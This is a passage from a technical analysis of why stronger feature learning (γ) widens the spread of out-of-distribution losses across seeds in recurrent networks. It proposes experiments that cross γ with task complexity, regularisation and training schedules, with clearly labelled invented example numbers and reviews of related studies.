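Adding output channels can reduce the measured spread even if the networks are no more alike, because mean squared error averages over channels. If each channel's loss has a standard deviation of 0.04 across seeds and the channels fail independently, the average over four channels has a standard deviation of 0.02. Under the same assumption, going from two to three dimensions in path integration would cut the standard deviation by 18%. Channels in one network share units, so their failures are probably related and the true reduction is smaller. Calculating the spread for each channel separately would remove the problem.

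Another weakness of the coefficient of variation in the early version is that it falls when all networks get worse together. The standard deviation in the later version does not have this problem, but it still falls when errors average out over channels.

#### The test changes with the task

Huang and colleagues always tested at twice the training length, so networks trained on longer delays also faced longer tests. If longer trials made the losses of any network vary more, these networks should have varied more, but they varied less. This is only weak evidence against the difficulty explanation, because the doubled test may be about equally hard for networks trained on short and long delays. If a memory drifts steadily, doubling the delay quadruples the squared error, whether the original delay was 20 steps or 40. And because training stops at a loss threshold, networks trained on longer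 delays must drift more slowly to reach it.

### Two ways to strengthen feature learning, with opposite results

More complex tasks also produced stronger feature learning. The weights moved further from their starting values and kernel alignment fell, just as they did when γ increased. But the spread of OOD losses fell with complexity and rose with γ:

| | Feature learning, by both measures | Dynamics on training trials | Spread of OOD losses |
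|---|---|---|---|
| Larger γ | Stronger | More alike | Larger |
| More complex task | Stronger | More alike | Smaller |

Neither the strength of feature learning nor the similarity of the dynamics is enough to predict how much out-of-distribution behaviour varies. In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues expected networks with similar dynamics to give similar outputs on unfamiliar inputs. The complexity results agreed with this, but the γ sweep they added later did not.

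**Constraints outweigh richer learning.** Stronger feature learning may always widen the spread, while the extra requirements of a complex task narrow it more. The overfitting hypothesis depends on something like this being true. If it is, γ should widen the spread at every level of complexity. The gap between a simple and a complex task should also be larger at equal kernel alignment than the one Huang and colleagues saw, because richer learning would no longer offset part of the narrowing.

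**Only surplus feature learning does harm.** A complex task needs many new features, so most of the change in the network may be useful. A large γ forces the network to change even on a simple task that doesn't require it. Each task may therefore have a best strength of feature learning, as Yeom and colleagues found for image classifiers. If so, the spread would first fall and then rise as γ increases, with the turning point at a larger γ for more complex tasks. Over some range, raising γ would widen the spread on a simple task and narrow it on a complex one.

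Something else that changes with γ may be responsible for the wider spread in out-of-distribution behaviour. Huang and colleagues raised the learning rate in step with γ but did not need to when they varied task complexity. They also used different networks for the two experiments, with μP for the γ sweep and the standard design for task complexity. If the higher learning rate widened the spread, feature learning might not widen it in either experiment. Most of the effect of γ should then disappear when the learning rate is not raised with it.

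The fall with complexity may come from averaging. If so, it should disappear when we score one channel at a time. But there is also a fall with longer memory and with the added objective, which counts against averaging as a full explanation, since neither change adds more copies of the same problem.

These readings can be partly true together. For example, averaging could exaggerate a real effect of constraints.

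### Crossing complexity with γ

Each experiment changed only one factor, and the two used different kinds of network, so they cannot show whether the effect of γ depends on the task. Training networks on every combination of task complexity and γ would show this. Delayed discrimination with and without the added objective suits this design because both versions have the same inputs and original output. We can then give every network the same test and score only its answer about which pulse was stronger.

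1. Choose at least four values of γ, since two values cannot reveal a spread that falls and then rises.
2. Train a group of networks for each combination of γ and objective, on delays of 5 to 20 steps, using one network design and the same sets of initial weights throughout.
3. Train a reference group for each combination in the same way, but on delays of 5 to 40 steps.
4. Test all of them on the same trials with delays of 40 steps, and save the outputs.
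5. Calculate kernel alignment from the original output alone, so that the added one does not affect the comparison.

The lowest loss of any reference network estimates how hard the test is for this design. This estimate can only be too high, because a better-trained network might reach a lower loss. The average loss of each reference group shows what training with that γ and objective usually achieves on long delays. Subtracting it from the OOD loss of the matching group gives the excess. If losses at high γ vary as much among networks trained on long delays as among those trained on short delays, then training on short delays did not cause the variation.

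#### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented, and it has only two values of γ for simplicity. "Simple" means without the added objective and "complex" means with it.

| Training | Kernel alignment | Mean OOD loss | Mean loss of reference group | Excess loss | Standard deviation of OOD loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, low γ | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.040 |
| Simple, high γ | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.080 |
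| Complex, low γ | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.020 |
| Complex, high γ | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.030 |

Suppose also that the best of all the reference networks has a loss of 0.03. The mean loss of 0.18 for the simple task at high γ then has three parts: 0.03 from the difficulty of the test, 0.02 from the limits of ordinary training at that γ, and an excess of 0.13 from training only on short delays.

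To summarise the effects on excess loss, we can fit

excess = β₀ + β_C · C + β_γ · G + β_I · C · G,

where C is 1 for the complex task and 0 for the simple one, and G is 1 for high γ and 0 for low. Here β₀ is 0.06, the excess for the simple task at low γ. Raising γ on the simple task adds β_γ = 0.07, and adding the objective at low γ contributes β_C = −0.03. The interaction β_I is −0.05, because γ adds 0.07 on the simple task but only 0.02 on the complex one.

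If task difficulty were the whole explanation, the excess would hardly change with γ. Suppose the reference group for the simple task had a mean loss of 0.12 at high γ instead of 0.05. The excess would then be 0.06 at both values of γ, and the whole rise in OOD loss from 0.10 to 0.18 would come from networks that cannot learn long delays well at high γ. The OOD losses would be the same in either case, so they cannot distinguish overfitting from difficulty on their own. Even a rise in the excess does not prove overfitting, since a network may do badly on long delays without ever having been better at them.

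#### Comparing networks with equal feature learning

The last column of the table reproduces the puzzle. On the simple task, raising γ doubles the standard deviation from 0.040 to 0.080, while adding the objective at low γ halves it to 0.020. But the objective also lowers kernel alignment from 0.9 to 0.7, which means stronger feature learning. An alignment of 0.7 is halfway between the alignments at low and high γ, so without the objective we would expect a standard deviation of about 0.060. At equal feature learning, then, the objective reduces the standard deviation by about 0.040. The net reduction is only 0.020 because the stronger feature learning raises the standard deviation by about 0.020.

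This calculation assumes that a given fall in kernel alignment has the same effect whether γ or the task caused it. That assumption is wrong if only surplus feature learning does harm. There is some reason to doubt it in the invented numbers, where a fall of 0.4 in alignment adds 0.040 to the standard deviation on the simple task but only 0.010 on the complex one.

#### Choosing a scale and a number of seeds

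Whether γ and complexity interact can depend on the scale used for the spread. If the standard deviation for the complex task at high γ were 0.040 instead of 0.030, raising γ would double the standard deviation on both tasks. The raw values would show an interaction, because the increase would be 0.020 on the complex task and 0.040 on the other, but their logarithms would not. Logarithms are the more natural scale here because drift multiplies errors.

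In the table, the change in γ multiplies the standard deviation by 2 on the simple task and by 1.5 on the complex one, so the second factor is 0.75 times the first. With 50 seeds in each group and Gaussian losses, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is about 0.50 to 1.11. The experiment would detect the effect of γ on each task but could not show that the two effects differ.

Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 190 seeds per group. If the losses had tails as heavy as in the earlier example of squared errors, it would take about 820 per group. The four main groups alone would then need about 3,300 networks, nearly as many as the 3,400 that Huang and colleagues trained for their whole project. It therefore makes sense to start with tasks and values of γ that are far apart, where any interaction should be largest, and to compare disagreement between outputs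 as well as the standard deviation of losses.

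## Testing overfitting against other explanations

If the excess loss on longer trials rises with γ, task difficulty cannot explain it, but overfitting to the training distribution is still only one possible explanation. Several other faults would also raise the average OOD loss and its spread across seeds, and the measurements that Huang and colleagues report cannot distinguish between these explanations. Further measurements could, and many of them require no new training.

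### What each explanation predicts

Underspecification means that the training task allows several solutions and γ changes which ones networks with different seeds reach, but no network loses a better memory by fitting the training trials more closely. Over-alignment means that networks follow the accidental average of a small, fixed set of trials. Unequal training means that groups with different γ stop training at different losses or after different numbers of steps.

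Numerical instability could come from the higher learning rate at large γ, because Adam's steps stay about as large as the learning rate even near the end of training. Suppose the rate is 0.0005 at γ = 1 and 0.004 at γ = 8, and the last step happens to move all the recurrent weights in a coordinated way. The factor that multiplies a stored value at each time step can then change by as much as the learning rate. If it grows by that much, a value that was stored perfectly before the last step becomes 2% too large after 40 time steps at γ = 1, and 17% too large at γ = 8. The error at γ = 8 is only 8% after 20 time steps, the longest delay in training.

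Greater sensitivity to noise resembles the hypersensitivity that Huang and colleagues mention in their 2026 summary. Their networks run without added noise, so the disturbances would have to be small errors left over from training. The last alternative explanation is an error that the networks share, which increases the spread of squared loss across networks even if their outputs disagree no more than before.

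The table lists what each explanation predicts as γ increases.

| Explanation | Loss on new in-distribution trials | OOD loss during training | Output disagreement on longer trials | Effect of regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the training distribution | As low as at small γ, or lower | Falls, then rises while in-distribution loss still falls | Rises if seeds overfit in different ways | Lowers mean and spread, most at large γ |
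| Underspecification | Same at every γ | Levels off without a steady rise | Rises | Lowers the spread; the mean can go either way |
| Over-alignment | Higher, despite equal training loss | Rises together with in-distribution loss | Small if all seeds train on the same trials | Depends on the penalty; more trials remove the problem |
| Unequal training | Differs between groups | Similar at every γ once training is matched | Similar at every γ once training is matched | No special effect at large γ |
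| Numerical instability | Jumps from step to step | Jumps from step to step | Rises, even between nearby steps of one run | A lower final learning rate helps more than a penalty |
| Sensitivity to noise | Same without noise, higher with it | No fixed pattern | Rises with the amount of noise | Training with noise helps most |
| Shared error | Same at every γ | Stays high or rises in all seeds alike | Unchanged | Mean and spread of the loss fall, but disagreement does not |

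These are the simplest forms of the explanations, and several can be true at once. For example, if all seeds overfit in the same way, overfitting would explain the higher average loss, but the wider spread would come from squaring the error they share.

### OOD loss over training time

At several points in training, we measure each network's loss on new trials of ordinary length (in-distribution) and on longer ones (OOD). If we saved copies of the networks during training, we only need to run them on these trials. Otherwise we have to repeat the training runs once. If overfitting is the explanation, the OOD loss should fall at first and then rise while the in-distribution loss is still falling, as in Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's language model.

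In this invented example, both versions of the high-γ group finish with the same two losses.

| Loss on new trials of ordinary length | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD loss, low γ | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| OOD loss, high γ, with overfitting | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| OOD loss, high γ, without overfitting | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the networks are worse on longer trials than the low-γ group throughout training, and their memory was never better at an earlier stage. This result would be strong evidence against overfitting. Huang and colleagues report OOD losses only at the end of training, when the last two rows are identical.

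The spread across seeds can be tested the same way. If the standard deviation grows mainly after the OOD loss reaches its minimum, overfitting could explain the variability as well as the average. If the seeds already differ as much at the minimum as at the end of training, something else made them differ.

OOD loss can also rise when a network's memory has not got worse. In delayed discrimination, the correct output is +1 or −1. Suppose a network gets the sign right on 80% of long trials both early and late in training, but its outputs grow from ±0.5 to ±1. Its squared loss then rises from 0.65 to 0.80, so the share of correct signs is worth recording too.

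The end of a noisy curve will nearly always be higher than its lowest point, even if only the noise has changed. We can avoid this bias by choosing the lowest point on one set of test trials and measuring the rise from that point on another.

The stopping rule may have limited overfitting in some tasks. Huang and colleagues stopped training at a mean squared error of 0.001 in flip-flop memory, 0.01 in delayed discrimination, and 0.05 in the other two tasks. A sine wave between −1 and 1 has a mean square of 0.5, so an error of 0.05 is a tenth of the signal's mean square. A network that stops there may have fitted some peculiarities of its training distribution, but it has not fitted the whole distribution closely. Training some networks well past the threshold would show whether a closer fit worsens performance on longer trials.

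To check for instability, we can briefly continue training the saved networks with a much lower learning rate. If the high-γ networks then become as consistent on longer trials as the others, the last few large steps caused the spread. If overfitting caused it, the spread should remain or even grow, since the networks would fit the training trials slightly better.

Elsewhere in this project, Huang and colleagues found that feature learning became unstable and collapsed in the widest flip-flop networks under the standard parameterisation. But that instability came from the networks' width, and they used μP in the γ experiment partly to prevent it.

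### Output disagreement and ensembles

Measuring how far the outputs of networks trained from different seeds differ on each long trial requires only the trained networks. If this difference stays flat as γ increases while the standard deviation of the losses rises, the networks' behaviour has not become more variable across seeds. Overfitting could still explain the average loss, but there would be no extra variability in behaviour for it to explain.

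If disagreement does rise, we can plot it at every time step of a long trial to see when the increase appears. If seeds already disagree more at high γ within the first 20 steps, that suggests unequal training or instability. If the increase appears only after step 20, it is consistent with overfitting, underspecification or an unstable memory. We can also compare two checkpoints of the same network saved a few training steps apart. If they disagree nearly as much as two different seeds do, the seed is not the main cause of the disagreement.

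We can also average the same outputs into an ensemble to see how much of the rise in OOD loss comes from errors that all the seeds share.

Ensembles cannot separate overfitting from underspecification, because both can produce errors that differ between seeds and cancel in the average. But if averaging removes most of the rise, a shared error is not the main cause. That result would also make over-alignment unlikely if all the seeds trained on the same trials, because they would all have fitted the same accidental average.

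### Several kinds of shift

If high-γ networks fail only on longer trials, a fault in their memory is a better explanation than a general tendency to overfit. In delayed discrimination, other shifts to test include stronger pulses, longer pulses, and noisier inputs.

In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) varied both noise and trial length. For each task, they compared 40 ordinary networks (ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights) with two networks that a penalty had pushed toward unusual solutions. They trained the second of these two to differ from both the first and an ordinary network.

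| Task | Result for the unusual networks |
|---|---|
| Keep a running total of whichever of two signals a cue selects | The second did moderately better under heavy noise and still coped with longer trials |
| Flip-flop memory | Nearly the same as ordinary networks, except that the second did moderately better under heavy noise |
| Remember an angle through a delay | The first did much better when noise was heavy and the delay took up more of the trial, but much worse when the delay was short; the second was never better |

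The ordinary networks usually did better under the training conditions. Doing best in training and worse elsewhere is what we would expect from overfitting to the training distribution. But the penalty competes with the task during training, so the unusual networks would probably have done worse in training anyway. There were also only two unusual networks per task, and they did better mainly under heavy noise. The experiment shows underspecification, in that ordinary training doesn't find existing solutions that do better under some shifts, but this may or may not involve overfitting.

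#### Sensitivity to noise

We can test noise separately by adding small random disturbances to the hidden state and measuring the variance of the output. Qian and Pehlevan's 2026 analysis of memory networks gives a formula for this variance in a linear network. Each disturbance affects the output by an amount that depends on how long ago it occurred, and the variance is the strength of the noise times the sum of the squares of these effects over the delay.

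We can apply this formula to the earlier model of a single persistent memory, trained at a delay of 5. The table gives the output variance for noise of strength 1.

| γ | Variance at delay 5 | Variance at delay 10 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 120 | 121 | 1.0 times |
| 1 | 5.1 | 7.8 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 3.0 times |
| 8 | 0.95 | 27 | 28 times |

At the trained delay, stronger feature learning makes this network less sensitive to noise. In the lazy network, the memory fades and the network then has to amplify what is left, including the noise. At the longer delay, however, the memory at γ = 8 grows, and the noise grows with it. Testing noise only at the trained delay could therefore make high-γ networks look robust when they are not, so we need to test both delays.

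If high-γ networks vary more than the others even on trials of ordinary length, general sensitivity to noise is a simpler explanation than overfitting. If they vary more only on longer trials, a memory that grows past the trained delay could explain it, whether or not overfitting caused the growth.

### A wider training distribution

In the next test, we continue training half of the saved networks on delays of 5 to 40 steps and the other half, for equally long, on the original delays of 5 to 20. The second half is a control, because extra training alone might help. If a small amount of training on the wider range removes most of the difference between high and low γ, the high-γ networks probably needed only a small correction. If they need about as much training as a new network, their memory was not close to adequate for long delays, which is hard to reconcile with overfitting late in training.

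Widening the training distribution would also help if underspecification were the cause, since training on longer delays rules out solutions that fail on them. We still need the OOD loss over the course of training to tell the two explanations apart.

We can also train a new group of networks on each of the two delay ranges and test both groups at many delays. If the networks have fitted their own training range, the loss should start to climb near 20 steps in one group and near 40 in the other. Steady drift or sensitivity to noise should instead make the loss grow smoothly with the delay, with no bend at the edge of the training range.

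#### The order of training can matter

Two groups of networks can finish training on the same distribution and still differ on longer delays. In *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Haviv, Rivkind and Barak (2019) trained gated networks to watch a series of noisy images, recognise the one that showed a digit or an object, and name it when a later signal arrived. The full task had ten classes and trials of up to 20 steps. Networks failed to learn it directly, so Haviv and colleagues made it harder in stages. One group began with two classes and gradually received the others, while the other group began with trials of at most 6 steps, which gradually became longer.

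Both groups reached similar accuracy on the full task. The group that had begun with short trials was more accurate on longer delays, for both kinds of image and both types of gated network tested.

Haviv and colleagues traced the difference to slow points, which are patterns of activity that hardly change from one step to the next. Each class had its own slow point, whose speed they measured as the distance the hidden state moves in one step. They found that the networks retained classes with slower points better over long delays. The tests with digits used delays of up to 1,000 steps, 50 times the length of the longest training trial.

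They also followed the slow points through training. When the trials became longer in stages, the points gradually slowed down. When new classes were added instead, their speeds jumped, and each new class took over part of an existing class's region. That existing class then lost more accuracy than the rest. In that case, learning more of the task damaged memories that had worked, which resembles overfitting. But the damage depended on the order of training, since the group with gradually longer trials learned the same task without it.

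These experiments did not vary the strength of feature learning, so they do not explain the effect of γ. But they show that networks with the same final task and accuracy can still behave differently on longer delays. If γ changes the order in which a network learns the parts of its task, it could change the speed of the slow points in the same way.

Haviv and colleagues then repaired the memory by training for another 5,000 steps, after the original 140,000, with an added penalty on the speed of the hidden state. Accuracy on very long delays improved dramatically. It would be useful to apply the same penalty at each value of γ. If it removed the differences in OOD loss between groups, we would know that drifting memories cause them. We would still need the earlier saved networks to find out whether the memories had once drifted less.

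### Regularisation and network width

Huang and colleagues added two kinds of penalty to the training loss. The low-rank penalty is

λ · (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the recurrent weights, which measure how strongly the weights act along separate directions of activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It favours networks that use only a few directions. The sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it pushes many weights to zero.

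The two penalties and widening the networks at a fixed γ of 1 each reduced the spread of OOD losses in all four tasks. All three changes also made the networks' dynamics and weights more alike.

Better-matched training losses alone did not explain the smaller spread under the low-rank penalty. In sine wave generation, the coefficient of variation of the final training loss was 13.9%, 14.3% and 15.9% at three strengths of the penalty, so it did not fall along with the spread on longer trials.

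Engineers often use weight penalties to reduce overfitting, so the result fits the hypothesis. But a penalty can also make networks trained from different seeds behave alike without improving any of them. Consider the earlier model with output p·x₁ + q·x₂, where x₂ is 0 throughout training. Without a penalty, the weight q keeps its random starting value. A penalty drives q to 0 in every network, so the spread on new data disappears whether the correct answer is x₁, which makes all the networks right, or x₁ + x₂, which makes them all wrong by the same amount.

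The change in average OOD loss therefore matters. If the average fell along with the spread, overfitting and a smaller shared error are both possible. If it stayed the same or rose, the penalties mainly made the networks choose the same solution, as we would expect from underspecification. Huang and colleagues plot the average against the standard deviation for width and for both penalties, but they describe in the text how the average changed only for γ.

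The result for width is harder to explain by overfitting in its simplest form, since a larger network has more freedom to fit peculiarities of its training data. Averaging random differences over many units, as described earlier, would reduce the spread at any γ. In delayed discrimination, the wider networks also learned slightly more lazily, whereas kernel alignment changed by less than 0.1 across widths in the other tasks. Weaker feature learning goes with a smaller OOD spread in the γ experiment, so it could account for part of the apparent effect of width there.

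The penalties may also work by weakening feature learning, since they may limit how far training moves the weights. Measuring kernel alignment with and without a penalty would show whether the penalty weakens feature learning.

#### Combining penalties with γ

Huang and colleagues varied the penalties and γ in separate experiments. If a larger γ causes overfitting and the penalty reduces that overfitting, the penalty should help most at large γ. Suppose that without a penalty the standard deviation of OOD losses is 0.040 at low γ and 0.080 at high γ. If a penalty lowered these to 0.028 and 0.056, it would reduce both by 30%, but γ would still double the spread, so the effect we want to explain would remain. If it lowered them to 0.028 and 0.045, γ would increase the spread by only about 60%, and this smaller increase is what the hypothesis predicts.

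This experiment takes the most compute of the tests, because it needs a group of networks for every combination of γ and penalty strength. All the groups should reach the same loss, excluding the penalty, on new in-distribution trials. Otherwise, a strong penalty could leave the task half learned and reduce the spread by making every network perform equally poorly.

### The works cited beside the hypothesis

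In the May 2025 version of their paper, Huang and colleagues cite four works next to the sentence about overfitting. All four compare the internal representations of separately trained networks, and none is about overfitting.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, with a simple trainable layer in between. When the two networks differed only in their starting weights, the combined network's error rose by at most 3 percentage points. Early layers from a network that had trained for longer could improve a weaker network. These results do not support the idea that a closer fit to the training distribution does harm, but they do not conflict with the overfitting hypothesis either, because the networks were tested on ordinary test images rather than out-of-distribution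 ones.

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) trained 5,400 image models, with 50 seeds for each setting. A representation is disentangled if separate parts of it stand for separate properties, such as an object's colour and position. Their method assumes that disentangled representations are alike across seeds and that others differ, so it ranks models by how closely they match models from other seeds. Models that matched more closely also tended to do better on two later tasks, whereas Huang and colleagues found more similar dynamics together with worse OOD losses.

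The remaining two works are less directly related to the question. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) developed ways to match individual neurons, or groups of them, between networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the representations of different models become more alike as the models grow.

Even that trend is disputed. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between performance and similarity appears with only one measure, which compares each input's nearest neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports Gröger and colleagues' suggestion that chance correlations may explain some of the similarity.

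The four citations would fit better beside Huang and colleagues' nearby statement that networks with a high γ learn similar features. The evidence for overfitting therefore has to come from their own experiment.

Bansal and colleagues' method could still help test whether a memory network's failure on longer trials comes from its memory or its readout. We could connect the recurrent part of one network to the readout of another, train the connecting layer on trials of ordinary length, and then test the combination on longer ones. If the combination fails whenever the network that supplied the recurrent part had failed, the problem is in the memory. If a different readout fixes the failure, the problem was in the original readout.

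### Follow-up work from 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the γ experiment and measured losses on longer trials. In their paper's checklist, Huang and colleagues announce a theoretical follow-up on linear recurrent networks, but it concerns how feature learning affects dynamics and weights, not OOD losses.

*A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analyses networks that learn to keep a gradually fading total of their input. Without noise, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output. Noise in the hidden state makes some of these sets better than others, because the readout can avoid the noisier directions of activity. When the starting weights are small, training strengthens the less noisy directions faster.

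One could train high-γ networks with noise in their hidden state and test them on longer trials without noise. If their behaviour varied much less than that of networks trained without noise, while the loss on ordinary trials stayed the same, a lack of robustness would explain the original result at least as well as overfitting does. Vastola and Rajan's theory does not predict the outcome of this test, since it covers linear networks and does not compare different strengths of feature learning.

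*Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) gives a reason not to judge these explanations by the networks' weights. Ger and Barak built two simple linear networks with different weights and identical outputs, which stayed identical when noise was added to the input. The networks behaved differently only when training resumed and they learned in different ways. Weight differences of this kind cannot cause spread in OOD loss, because the networks give the same output for every input. Some of the extra difference in recurrent weights at high γ may be of this kind.
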